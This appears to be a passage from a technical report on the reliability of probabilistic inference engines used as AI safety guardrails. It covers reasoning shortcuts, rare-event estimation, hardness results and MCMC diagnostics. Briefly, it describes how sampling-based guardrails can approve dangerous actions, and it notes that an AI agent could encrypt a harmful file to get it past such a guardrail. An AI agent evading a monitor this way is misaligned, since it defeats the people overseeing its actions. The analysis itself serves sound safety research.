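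Useful extra questions are not always available, so much of the work since 2025 has tried to use very few concept labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) anchors each concept to a few labelled examples, or prototypes, and classifies a new image by its distance from them. According to the overview, one example per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling everything if the network's internal representations of the concepts form separate clusters. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one labelled example per concept, to choose among concept meanings that fit the data equally well. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) needs no such examples. It ties each network output to exactly one logical statement, which greatly reduced shortcuts on variants of the digit task.

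According to the overview, supplying concept labels or prototypes prevented all shortcuts on the digit tasks and on two sets of artificial images, but none of the four strategies that researchers had tried on the driving data prevented all shortcuts there. The overview also warns against using a large pretrained model to supply missing labels, since such models can misjudge even basic concepts.

Two other methods aim to detect the ambiguity before training, without concept labels. A tool called countrss estimates how many shortcuts a task allows, using only the rules and the combinations of concepts in the data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of pedestrians and red lights, and gives a procedure for checking whether the rules allow exactly one interpretation of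 the concepts. The same kind of analysis would show that the count in the water example leaves the posterior undetermined.

If the ambiguity can't be removed, a system can at least report it. A method called BEARS trains several networks and pushes them towards different interpretations, so that its confidence falls where the labels permit more than one interpretation. Another method uses a generative diffusion model to represent correlated concepts. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) criticises both methods for leaving the training objective unchanged, and proposes adding existing domain knowledge to it. In the water example, averaging the two models with equal weight gives a contamination probability of about 0.32. This average reflects the ambiguity better than either model's answer alone, but it can only be computed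 if someone has thought of both models.

### Testing one component at a time

Supporters of explicit world models can reply that a system with separate components allows tests that a single large network does not. An operator who can't tell the two water models apart by counting field readings can run the sensor on 2,000 samples that a laboratory has certified as clean. The first model predicts 100 false alarms and the second 63, with chance variation of about 10 either way. If the result is close to 63 and the true-positive rate is 0.95, the 0.059 rate of positive field readings implies a prior of 0.03 and a posterior near 0.483. The operator can work this out without opening any suspect batches.

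Testing components also helps predict how a system will perform on combinations that nobody has tested. A digit reader has only ten kinds of digit to recognise, so its developers can measure its accuracy on each. If the program adds correctly, they can use those ten measurements to predict accuracy on a million different sums of two three-digit numbers. They can't do this for a network that maps images straight to sums.

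However, checking that a component's false-positive rate is 0.05 to within 0.001, with 95% confidence, takes about 180,000 clean samples. Checking twenty such components would take about 3.6 million, and the bound derived above would still be 0.8 for evidence with probability 0.05.

Separate components are also easier to replace. Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, gives the hypothetical example of a security camera that detects someone carrying a box to the gate at 22:04. The system combines a burglary rate from the police, delivery hours from the courier company, the household's own orders and the camera's image recognition. If the household cancels its order, one probability changes, the posterior updates, and a record shows why. A single network that had learned all of this together would need retraining to make the same change. Soru's system is a proposal, and he concedes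 that confidences taken from language models vary with the model and the phrasing, so a probability may be inaccurate even if its source is recorded.

Finally, people can impose constraints on the learned components. If a network gives an object a probability of 0.9 of being a cup and 0.6 of being a container, the probabilities are inconsistent, since every cup is a container. Soru would adjust such outputs automatically, for example by setting both to 0.75. This restores consistency, but if the object is a shoe, both numbers are still wrong. Marra and colleagues point to the option of letting users correct a concept directly when the network's reading differs from theirs.

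### When a neural component stays opaque

Component tests cannot detect a mistake in how the components fit together. Suppose the sensor gives two positive readings on the same batch, and the world model treats its errors as independent. The posterior probability of contamination is then 0.785. But if the false alarms come from harmless iron in the water and the sensor always repeats its first reading, the second reading adds nothing and the correct posterior is still 0.161. Tests on single readings would confirm the sensor's rates of 0.95 and 0.05 exactly. In terms of the bound, the component for the second reading is off by as much as 0.95, because its error depends on the first reading, which the tests ignored. According to Marra and colleagues, it is an open problem when guarantees on individual components extend to the complete system.

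The reply is also weak if people cannot observe what a component is supposed to estimate. Someone can label photographs of digits, and a laboratory can certify water as clean, but nobody has reliable labels for "this plan would cause serious harm in ten years" or "this person intends to deceive". A network that outputs such a probability can be tested only through its effect on final answers, the same arrangement that produced the shortcuts. Naming the output "harm" or "intent" makes the world model readable but does not make it correct. Marra and colleagues write that an explanation built from these symbols is faithful to the reasoning step but does not explain how the network produced them.

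Worden suggests that a safety argument should hold whatever the neural network does. A network that only proposes guesses can meet this standard if it gives every possibility some chance and the engine draws enough samples to correct its errors. A network that supplies the likelihood of a sensor reading cannot meet it, because the engine treats that likelihood as correct. The safety argument then needs evidence about the network, which is easier to gather when the network has a narrow job. A sensor model with two outputs, for example, can be tested thoroughly. If one network reads a full description of an agent's action and returns the probability of harm, the engine has only that number to work with, so the system is as opaque as the network alone. The same applies when a language model writes the whole program, except that people can read the program's assumptions.

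## Does one algorithm mean one level of error?

Suppose the world model is correct, so only the engine can make mistakes. Supporters of fixed engines argue that using one algorithm for every query makes the engine equally reliable on all of them. "Equally reliable" can mean that the engine follows the same procedure each time, that it has the same guarantee in the limit, or that its errors are the same size within a fixed compute budget.

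### Three meanings of uniform reliability

Every engine described so far follows a fixed procedure, because its code does not change from one query to the next. So does a trained neural network, which multiplies by the same weights for every query. A fixed procedure is easier to audit when people can read it, but it is not necessarily accurate.

An engine gives every query the same guarantee in the limit if its answer to each one converges to the posterior as computation increases. The convergence proof for Metropolis-Hastings provides this kind of guarantee.

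An engine has the same error within a fixed budget if, after a given amount of computation, its answers to all queries are about equally close to the posterior. Users need this property most because every real run stops after a finite amount of computation.

| Engine | Same guarantee in the limit? | Same error within a fixed budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration of a finite list of states | Yes, and it reaches the exact answer in finitely many steps | Yes if it finishes; if it doesn't, there is no answer |
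| Rejection sampling | Yes, if the evidence has nonzero probability | The same absolute margin for all queries about the same evidence, by the Hoeffding bound, but not the same relative error |
| Importance sampling | Yes, if the proposal covers every possible state | No, because the error depends on how often the proposal reaches the states that matter to the query |
| Metropolis-Hastings | Yes, if the proposals connect all the states | No, because the error depends on how well the chain mixes and on the query |

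The argument for fixed engines therefore holds fully for enumeration whenever it finishes, but only partly for the sampling engines people use when enumeration would take too long.

### A chain that stays in one mode

Suppose a town's water sensors have raised a cluster of alarms. The world model allows two explanations. In mode A, with 70% of the posterior, the sensors come from a faulty batch. In mode B, with 30%, a sewage pipe is leaking upstream. Moving between the modes means changing many unknowns at once, and most proposals change only one or two, so a chain in mode A leaves it with probability one in a million per step.

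An operator runs four Metropolis-Hastings chains of 10,000 steps each, all starting in A. The chance that none of them leaves is (1 − 0.000001)^40,000, or about 96%. In that case, every recorded state is in A and the four chains agree.

Suppose both explanations give the next reading a 40% chance of being positive. The engine returns about 0.4, which is correct, and the operator can confirm it by watching the next few hundred readings. If the operator asks whether the pipe is leaking, the engine uses the same record of states but returns 0, when the correct probability is 0.3, and nobody can check that without digging.

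The other 4% of runs do little better. A chain that crosses to B does so halfway through its run on average and then usually stays there, because detailed balance makes its chance of returning only 2.3 in a million per step. If one chain crosses, an eighth of the recorded states are in B on average, and never more than a quarter. Starting two chains in each mode would reveal B, but the engine would then usually return 0.5 because of where the operator started the chains.

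This is consistent with the convergence theorem, since a chain that runs long enough will visit B 30% of the time. But reducing the typical error to 0.01 takes about 1.3 billion steps, compared with about 2,100 independent draws from the posterior.

The checkable answer was right for a reason that applies beyond this example. Two modes can both have a large share of the posterior only if both explain the evidence well, so they will often agree about further evidence of the same kind. Questions about that evidence are usually the easiest to check. The modes are more likely to disagree about hidden causes, though some also predict different observable events. Replacing the sensors, for example, would end the alarms under A but not under B. Still, a system with a good record on checkable questions can make a large error on an uncheckable one, even when the world model and the code are both correct.

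### Harms too rare to appear in the sample

Independent draws from the exact posterior avoid the mixing problem, and the Hoeffding bound gives them the same margin of absolute error on every query. Their relative error, the error as a share of the true probability, still varies greatly from query to query.

| True probability | Expected number of "yes" states in 10,000 draws | Typical relative error |
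|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.059 | 590 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 32% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1,000% |

A run of 10,000 draws cannot accurately estimate a probability of one in a million. The draws contain no case 99% of the time, and the engine returns 0. Otherwise it returns at least 0.0001, which is a hundred times too high. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 cases, because a count of 100 typically varies by about 10, and getting 100 cases takes about 100 million draws.

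Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, give a formula for the number of draws that keeps the relative error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, when the true probability is p:

N = 4 × ln(2/δ) / (p × ε²)

For a 10% error at 95% confidence and a probability of one in a million, the formula gives about 1.5 billion draws. It also requires p, which the engine is meant to estimate. An engineer can substitute a lower bound on p, but Dagum and Chavez point out that for a network of n yes-or-no unknowns, the best bound anyone can compute is often around 1 in 2ⁿ. With 30 unknowns, using that bound would require about a thousand times as many draws as using the true value of p.

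This matters most for queries about severe harms, because people tolerate such harms only at very low probabilities. Suppose a guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues propose allows at most a one-in-a-million risk of some catastrophe per action, and an AI agent proposes an action whose true risk is ten times that. About 90% of the time, the catastrophe won't appear in 10,000 draws, so the estimated risk will be zero. A guardrail that compares the estimate with the tolerance would then allow the action, and if it allowed 100,000 such actions, people should expect about one catastrophe. Yet the absolute error of each estimate is only 0.00001, far inside the Hoeffding margin.

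A cautious guardrail could act on an upper bound instead of the estimate. However, after 10,000 draws without a single case, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability is still about 0.0003. This is 300 times the tolerance of one in a million, so the guardrail would have to block every action, including harmless ones. Lowering the bound to the tolerance would take about three million draws per action, all without a case.

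Dagum and Chavez found a way to avoid sampling the rare event. The engine assumes the harm, then fixes the remaining unknowns one at a time, each to its more probable value given everything fixed so far. Each choice therefore has a conditional probability of at least a half. This gives a complete state, whose score the engine can compute exactly. The joint probability of the harm and the evidence equals this score divided by the product of the conditional probabilities. For example, if the score is 0.0000002 and the conditional probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the joint probability is 0.0000002 / 0.2, or one in a million. The engine has to estimate only the three conditional probabilities, and about 225 independent draws for each would give a typical error of 10% in the joint probability. Repeating the procedure without assuming the harm gives the probability of the evidence, and dividing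 the joint probability by this gives the posterior.

This method gives rare and common events about the same relative error, but its speed depends on the world model. For each unknown, Dagum and Chavez take the largest factor by which its unobserved influences can change the probability of any of its values. They define the dependence value as the product of these factors, and the method's running time grows with the fourth power of that value. For ten yes-or-no unknowns with a factor of 2 each, the dependence value is 1,024 and its fourth power is about a trillion, while enumeration needs only 1,024 rows. The method is useful for large models in which most influences are weak.

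### What the hardness theorems rule out

The best-known limits on inference concern Bayesian networks, world models in which each unknown has a table listing its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct influences (its parents). Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can exactly answer every query on every Bayesian network in time that grows polynomially with the network's size.

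*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the proof encodes logical formulas as networks. Each variable in the formula becomes a fair coin flip, and deterministic nodes compute whether the formula is true. The formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)" is true for four of the eight combinations of a, b and c, so the network gives it probability 4/8. Computing this probability exactly also counts the formula's solutions, which makes exact inference #P-hard. (#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist, and researchers believe it to be much harder than NP.) Even telling whether the probability is zero or nonzero determines whether a solution exists. Any fixed bound on relative error would be enough to tell, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee one on every network unless P = NP.

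Absolute error is easier to control, at least for queries without evidence. For these, Kwisthout notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, an engine can run the model forward many times and count the outcomes. The number of runs depends on the required margin and confidence, not on the size of the network. For queries with evidence, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an absolute error below any fixed limit smaller than 0.5, unless P = NP. According to Kwisthout, their proof needs only one evidence variable and at most three parents per variable.

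An engine that answered 0.5 to every query would never be wrong by more than 0.5, so the theorem means that no efficient engine can guarantee to improve on it by any fixed amount. This is because an engine whose error was always below 0.5 could be used to find solutions to logical formulas. Suppose a formula has at least one solution, and we ask the engine for the probability that variable a is true given that the formula is true. If the engine returns 0.5 or more, some solution has a true, and if it returns less, some solution has a false. We fix a accordingly, simplify the formula and do the same for the next variable, b. After one query per variable, we have a solution. If the formula had none, the values we chose would fail when checked against it.

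The same limits apply to randomised algorithms and trained networks. Huggins explains that a randomised algorithm that succeeded with high probability on every Bayesian network would give every problem in NP an efficient randomised algorithm, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. If a neural network of moderate size met the same guarantee on every Bayesian network, anyone could use it to solve problems in NP quickly, however long its training had taken. Any fast method, learned or not, must therefore have a large error on some queries or offer no guarantee, so the theorems give no reason to prefer learned inference to a fixed engine.

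### Observations that no algorithm can handle

An engine can in principle compute the posterior of any model with finitely many states by enumerating them. With continuous quantities, this may be impossible even with unlimited time. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) proved in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that, for some world models, a computer can sample from the model to any desired accuracy but no computer can calculate the posterior.

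A simple example starts with a hidden coin flip. On heads, the program picks a fraction at random from a list of all fractions between 0 and 1. On tails, it picks a number uniformly from the whole interval, so the probability of getting a fraction is zero. Someone observes the number and asks whether the coin landed heads. The posterior probability of heads is 1 if the number is a fraction and 0 otherwise. But an inference engine reads the number digit by digit, and any finite string of digits could begin either kind of number, so the engine can never read enough digits to determine the answer.

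Ackerman and colleagues' main theorem shows that a posterior can be impossible to compute even if it doesn't jump between 0 and 1 everywhere, as the one in that example does. They constructed a pair of quantities whose posterior varies continuously with the observation, except on a set of observations with probability zero, and encoded in it how long every possible computer program takes to halt. An engine that could calculate this posterior could solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. They also proved that, for any algorithm that outputs only true facts about posteriors, the world model can be rewritten, without changing its probabilities, so that the algorithm outputs nothing informative.

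These results rule out a universal inference engine for continuous observations, but they barely constrain most practical models. Ackerman and colleagues proved that the posterior is computable if the observations are discrete, as in the water example, if the model supplies a computable conditional density, or if the measurement includes independent random noise with a sufficiently smooth, bounded density. Noise helps because it gives nearby readings similar likelihoods, so the first several digits of a reading are enough to approximate the posterior. Real instruments are noisy and report finitely many digits. The impossibility results are a larger concern for programs that condition on an exact equality between continuous quantities.

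### Are real models worst cases?

The usual reply to the hardness theorems is that they concern worst-case networks, while real models have structure that an engine can exploit. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* makes this point, with conditional independence as an example of such structure. Dagum and Luby (1997) gave the reply some theoretical support in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*. They showed that the hardness of approximation with little evidence depends on extreme conditional probabilities, meaning ones arbitrarily close to 0. For networks without such probabilities, they gave a randomised algorithm that guarantees a small relative error in polynomial time.

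Their condition limits the ratio between the highest and lowest probability that any value can have as its parents vary. For a positive reading from the water sensor, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. An engineer can calculate the ratio from the tables and so tell whether the guarantee applies before running anything. Huggins concludes that determinism is the problem, since encoding logical formulas requires nodes that are certain or nearly certain.

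But many of these models fail this condition. A probabilistic program consists largely of ordinary code, which is deterministic. Safety models also contain extreme probabilities because engineers build reliable parts. If a tank overflows with probability 0.99 when a valve fails and 0.00001 when it doesn't, the ratio is 99,000. Kwisthout adds that the guarantee requires a limit on the number of evidence variables. Without one, approximation is NP-hard again for any ratio limit above 1, and a guardrail usually has many evidence variables.

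Restricting a model to simple rules doesn't help much either. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, studied Horn formulas, which consist of rules such as "if the valve fails and the alarm is off, the tank overflows". Deducing what follows from such rules takes time proportional to their length. Computing a probability requires counting the situations that satisfy the rules, which is intractable, and for most of the restricted classes he studied, approximating the count is intractable too. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that, under standard complexity assumptions and one assumption about graphs, restricting the network's shape makes exact inference tractable only if it bounds the treewidth, a measure of how entangled the dependencies are. Both results concern the worst cases in each class, so they do not show that inference is hard for a typical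 model in the class.

Cryptography provides hard cases that occur in practice. Ackerman and colleagues mention one-way functions, which are easy to compute and, under standard assumptions, infeasible to reverse. A world model that includes such a function can be a few lines of code, yet no known engine can recover a random input from the output in reasonable time. An AI agent trying to get a harmful file past a guardrail could encrypt it. The guardrail might have a perfect model of the encryption and still be unable to compute the posterior over the file's contents. So hard models may be common when an adversary chooses them, even if scientists rarely write them.

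Inference can also fail on a small model without an adversary. Becker and colleagues, who built GenJAX, fitted a quadratic curve to data in which some points were outliers. Their first model ignored outliers, and importance sampling gave a tight fit to the wrong curve. A better model gave each point a 10% chance of being an outlier, which added a hidden yes-or-no variable per point. Importance sampling with 100,000 guesses, about as many as their graphics processor could hold, then picked out the likely outliers but left the curve very uncertain, and several of the curves it returned fitted the data badly. They label this result "bad inference, good model".

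Guessing failed because a single guess had to get the curve and all the outlier labels right at once. Becker and colleagues replaced it with a combination of two MCMC methods. Gibbs sampling redraws each point's label in turn from its exact probabilities given the current curve, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the posterior to adjust the curve given the labels. This combination found accurate curves on the same model.

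Both algorithms converge to the same posterior, and people can read both. But the accuracy of a finite run depended on someone choosing an algorithm that suited the model, so "one fixed engine for every model" describes the guarantee of convergence better than it describes practice. Becker and colleagues could see that the first result was poor by plotting the curves against the data. That check isn't possible for the probability of a harm that nobody can observe, because there is no data to plot the answer against.

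## Can a failed inference run be detected?

Becker and colleagues recognised their bad result because they could plot it against data. When users have no data to check an answer against, they have to judge the run from the sampler's output or test the engine on simulated cases with known answers.

### R-hat, effective sample size and divergences

Users of MCMC usually run several chains from different starting points and check whether they agree. The standard measure of agreement is R-hat. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, set out the version now in use. For one quantity in the world model, the software cuts each chain in half, which gives a set of half-chains with N draws each. W is the average variance within the half-chains, and V is the variance of their means. Then

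R-hat = √( (N − 1)/N + V/W )

If all the half-chains explore the same region, their means are nearly equal and R-hat is close to 1. Chains in different regions have different means, which raises V. Splitting each chain in half also detects a chain that is still drifting.

This formula misses chains that have the same mean but different spreads. Vehtari and colleagues gave one of four chains a third of the others' variance, and R-hat stayed well below the traditional threshold of 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. Their version replaces each draw with its rank among all the draws and converts the ranks to values from a normal distribution, so that extreme values can't distort the result. It repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median and reports the larger R-hat. They recommend at least four chains and a threshold of 1.01, but warn that the new version can also miss a failure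 to converge. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) looks for disagreement between chains at each quantile of the posterior, but still calls the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

Effective sample size (ESS) measures how much information the draws contain. Successive states of a chain resemble each other, so S draws are worth only

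ESS = S / ( 1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …) )

independent draws for estimating a mean, where ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring draws, ρ₂ the correlation between draws two steps apart, and so on. If ρ₁ is 0.98 and the correlation shrinks by the same factor at each further step, 40,000 draws are worth about 404 independent ones. That just passes the minimum of 400 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend for four chains.

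Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method Stan uses by default, can also warn of a failed run. It treats the current state as a particle moving over a surface that is low where the posterior density is high, and calculates the particle's path in small steps. On an exact path, the total energy would stay constant. A divergence is a path on which the calculated energy drifts so far that the calculation must have failed, usually because the surface bends too sharply for the step size. Divergences can therefore reveal a nearby region that the chain is failing to enter. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, point out that divergences sometimes miss a problem and sometimes appear without one, and that convergence diagnostics don't show the size or direction of a bias. Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025), in *RefineStat*, use measures like these to filter programs written by a language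 model, and accept a program that passes five of seven checks.

### Chains that agree on the wrong answer

In the town with the cluster of sensor alarms, 70% of the posterior was in mode A (faulty sensors) and 30% in mode B (a leaking pipe), and chains almost never crossed between them. R-hat can detect this problem only if the chains start in both modes. Suppose the pipe pressure averages 10 units under A and 6 under B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If all four chains start in A, R-hat for the pressure is about 1.00. It is 2.1 if one chain starts in B and 2.4 if two do.

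ESS fails in the same way. Vehtari and colleagues note that when chains are stuck in different modes, their ESS falls to roughly the number of modes found, which would be 2 here. If every chain is in A, ESS can be in the thousands.

R-hat also depends on which quantity is monitored. The two modes predict the same next sensor reading, so R-hat for that reading is about 1 even with two chains in each mode. An operator who monitored only this checkable quantity would miss that the chains disagreed completely about the leak.

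More chains help if their starting points are varied. If a random starting point leads to mode B 30% of the time, four chains all miss it 24% of the time, and nine all miss it 4% of the time. If only 1% of starting points lead to a mode, it takes 299 chains to get the risk of missing it below 5%. The share of starting points that lead to a mode need not match the mode's share of the posterior, so nobody can tell in advance how many chains are enough.

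*The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, September 2026) describes a diagnostic that calculates R-hat for every pair of chains and connects the pairs that fall below a threshold, 1.05 by default. Separate groups of connected chains indicate separate modes. A chain with no connections may have found its own mode or may have mixed badly. With two chains in each mode, the town's operator would learn that both explanations remain possible, which the operator could not learn from a single R-hat of 2.4. But the size of each group reflects where the chains started, not the explanations' probabilities of 70% and 30%. Gu and colleagues say that if every chain is connected, the chains may have explored the whole posterior or only one mode. The method needs at least two chains per mode, and usually many more. With ten chains and five modes that are equally easy to reach, their formula gives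 an average of 1.3 isolated chains.

### Why adding more checks does not settle it

Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, ran four chains of 20,000 steps on a posterior with two equal, well-separated peaks. All four started in the same peak and stayed there. Across 30 repetitions, the largest R-hat was 1.0023 and the smallest ESS was 4,858, so every run passed both diagnostics while missing half the posterior.

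He then proves that no finite list of checks can certify convergence, even if each check exactly compares the chain's average of some quantity with the true posterior average. Suppose the town's alarms have three possible explanations, and the only check is the predicted share of positive readings.

| Explanation | Chance that the next reading is positive | Correct posterior | Sampler's distribution |
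|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensors | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Leaking pipe | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Harmless iron | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both distributions predict positive readings 41% of the time, so the sampler passes the check even though it gives the leak a third of its correct probability. A second check could expose this error, but any finite set of such checks can miss some errors when the posterior is continuous. With m checks, the probabilities must satisfy m equations, plus one more because they must add up to 1. A continuous posterior can always be divided into m + 2 regions, which gives more unknowns than equations, so some shift of probability between the regions satisfies them all.

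The theorem shows that for any given list of checks, some failed chain passes them all. The chain in the proof starts from a distribution chosen to defeat that list, so the theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary runs fail undetected. Matsui Smola gives a bound on the remaining error that an operator could use to decide when to stop. For the part of the error that the checks don't measure, the bound requires an assumption about the error itself or about how far the starting distribution is from the posterior. Passing the checks can't confirm that assumption. For the measured part, the bound requires independent posterior draws or some other reference with a known error, which the town's operator doesn't have.

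Complexity theory gives another limit that applies to every possible diagnostic. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, consider a diagnostic that receives the rule for one step of a chain, a time t, and a correct upper bound t_max on the chain's mixing time. The mixing time is the number of steps the chain needs to come within total variation distance 1/4 of its long-run distribution from any start. The diagnostic must answer "converged" if this distance is at most 1/4 − δ by step t, and "not converged" if it is still above 1/4 + δ at step ct, where c ≥ 1. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable. The table gives the results for chains whose states are n bits long, with 0 ≤ δ < 1/4.

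| Question | Hardness | Condition on c |
|---|---|---|
| Has the chain converged from a given starting state? | SZK-hard | below (t_max / 4t) × ln(2 / (1 + 4δ)) |
| Has it converged from every starting state? | coNP-hard | below ((3/4 − δ) / 2) × √(t_max / (t²n³)) |
| Has it converged from every starting state, with no t_max given? | PSPACE-hard | at most exponential in a power of n |

SZK contains problems whose answers someone can prove without revealing anything else. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Researchers believe that the hard problems in these classes have no efficient algorithms. For δ above 0, Bhatnagar and colleagues also show that the first problem is in AM and coAM, classes defined by short interactive proofs, and that the second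 is in coAM. The third is in PSPACE and is therefore PSPACE-complete.

The first two results apply only if t_max is much larger than t. With c = 1 and δ = 0, the first needs t_max to be more than about 5.8 times t. An operator who knows t_max and can run that many steps doesn't need a diagnostic, so the hard problem is finding out whether it is safe to stop earlier. The results also describe the worst case. A diagnostic may work well on most chains that scientists run, but nobody can guarantee that an efficient one will work on all of them.

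### Testing the engine on simulated cases

The engine's output can't show what it has missed, but in a simulated case the truth is known. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) presents a test based on this, known as SBC.

1. Draw the unknowns from the prior.
2. Simulate evidence from them.
3. Run the engine on that evidence and keep L roughly independent draws.
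4. Count how many of the draws fall below the true value of the quantity of interest. This rank lies between 0 and L.
5. Repeat many times and check that every rank is equally common.

The test works because, given the simulated evidence, the true value is a draw from the exact posterior. If the engine's draws come from the same posterior, the true value is equally likely to have any rank among them. Too many extreme ranks mean the engine's posteriors are too narrow, and too many middle ranks mean they are too wide.

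Simulation-based calibration (SBC) applies to any world model that can simulate its own evidence and any engine that returns draws. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that it takes a lot of computation, because the engine has to run again for every simulated case. If one run takes an hour, 1,000 cases take 1,000 hours of computation.

Passing simulation-based calibration (SBC) is evidence only that the engine is calibrated on average over the prior. Talts and colleagues state that SBC gives no guarantee for any single observation. If one simulated town in 10,000 has a cluster of alarms like the real one, a test on 1,000 towns has about a 90% chance of including no such cluster, so a chain that always misses the leak will probably pass. A faulty engine can also pass because errors in opposite directions cancel.

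*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that the choice of quantity affects SBC too. An engine that ignores the evidence and always returns the prior will pass if the test ranks only the unknowns. In the water example, such an engine gives every batch a 1% chance of contamination. The correct figure is 16% after a positive reading and 0.05% after a negative one, so the engine's estimate is too low in the first case and too high in the second, and these errors cancel over all simulated batches. Modrák and colleagues recommend also ranking the likelihood, which depends on the evidence. After both kinds of reading, the true state explains the reading better, on average, than the engine's draws do, so the errors no longer cancel. They prove that quantities that depend on the evidence can in principle expose any mismatch, though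 a user still has to choose the right ones.

Another remedy is to inspect the ranks for a subset of the simulated evidence, which Modrák and colleagues trace to work from 2014. The ranks should be uniform for each possible set of evidence, so an engineer can simulate ten million towns and run the engine only on the thousand or so with a cluster of alarms. This is practical because simulation usually takes much less compute than inference. But narrowing the subset until it matches the real evidence exactly amounts to rejection sampling, which needs a very large number of simulations when the evidence is improbable.

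Säilynoja and colleagues use a different method to focus the test on the real evidence. They take draws from the engine's posterior for that evidence, simulate further evidence from each draw, run the engine on the real and simulated evidence together, and rank the original draw among the draws from that second run. In their test on a model with 50 groups of five observations, ordinary simulation-based calibration (SBC) found no problem even with many simulated cases, while their version detected bias. In another test, ordinary SBC flagged a problem that disappeared once the model had been conditioned on the observed data.

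This version can miss the failure in the two-mode case. If every chain starts in A, then every draw comes from A, the simulated evidence comes from A, and the second round of chains also stays in A. The engine behaves like a correct engine for a world in which leaks are impossible, so the ranks are uniform. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an engine's bias would stay consistent as evidence is added, but an engine that always leaves out the same mode has that kind of bias. Ordinary SBC avoids the problem because it draws its true values from the prior, not from the engine.

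Bidirectional Monte Carlo also depends on knowing one exact posterior draw, and it estimates ln P(E) from below and above. In the simplest case, the average of ln w, where w is the importance weight, is in the long run at most ln P(E) over the engine's own guesses and at least ln P(E) over exact posterior draws. The gap between the two averages equals the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between posterior and proposal, so it is zero only if the two distributions agree. Practical versions replace the single guess with a long sequence of intermediate distributions. Modrák and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Grosse and colleagues that used many simulated datasets to estimate the divergence between an approximate posterior and the exact one.

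The collapsed network proposes "present" once in a million draws, yet the average over its own guesses is −3.01, close to the true value of ln 0.059 = −2.83, so that average alone doesn't reveal the failure. The states that generated simulated positive readings are "present" 16% of the time, and the average over them is −1.05, which leaves a gap of 1.96 that does reveal it. For the network that proposes "present" with probability 0.13 instead of 0.161, the gap is only 0.008. The method works on models that can simulate evidence and score states, but no exact draw is available for the real evidence, so the operator has to assume that the engine performs about as well on it as on similar simulated evidence.

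### Methods that carry their own guarantee

Some methods give an assurance about the run on the real evidence. Pierre Jacob and colleagues developed a way to remove the bias that a chain's starting point leaves in a finite run, and Vehtari and colleagues point to it for users who can run 1,000 or more chains in parallel. The engine runs chains in pairs. Chain X is one step ahead of chain Y, and both follow the same rule with shared random numbers, arranged so that they eventually meet and then move together. If h is 1 when the answer is yes and 0 otherwise, the pair's estimate from step k onwards is

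h(X at k) + ( h(X at k+1) − h(Y at k) ) + ( h(X at k+2) − h(Y at k+1) ) + …

Every bracket after the chains meet is zero, so the sum is finite. X and Y have the same distribution at the same step, so on average their terms for that step cancel. This leaves the average of h after infinitely many steps, which is the posterior probability. The method needs a coupling that makes the chains meet soon enough, and someone has to design one for each type of sampler.

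An unbiased estimate can still be misleading. Suppose both chains start in mode A and typically meet after 1,000 steps. With 100 pairs, there is an 82% chance that no chain crosses to B, in which case the estimated probability of a leak is exactly 0. If one chain does cross, its pair needs about 300,000 more steps to meet, and the pair's estimate is around 300,000 or −300,000. The average over infinitely many pairs is the correct 0.3. The method has replaced bias with variance, which an operator will notice only if a chain crosses.

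Perfect sampling stops when it has an exact draw from the posterior. In the best-known algorithm, which Propp and Wilson published in 1996, the engine conceptually starts a copy of the chain from every possible state at some past time and runs all the copies to time 0 with the same random numbers. If the copies have merged by then, their common state is an exact draw. Otherwise, the engine starts further back and reuses the random numbers for the steps it has already run.

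The random walk on the two water states shows why the start has to be in the past. The walk moves from "absent" to "present" with probability 0.192 and always moves from "present" to "absent". If the random number is above 0.192, both copies merge at "absent". Otherwise they swap places. An engine that ran forwards and stopped at the first merger would therefore always return "absent". Reading the state at a fixed time 0 gives "present" with probability 0.192 / 1.192, or 0.161, which is the probability that an odd number of swaps followed the last merger.

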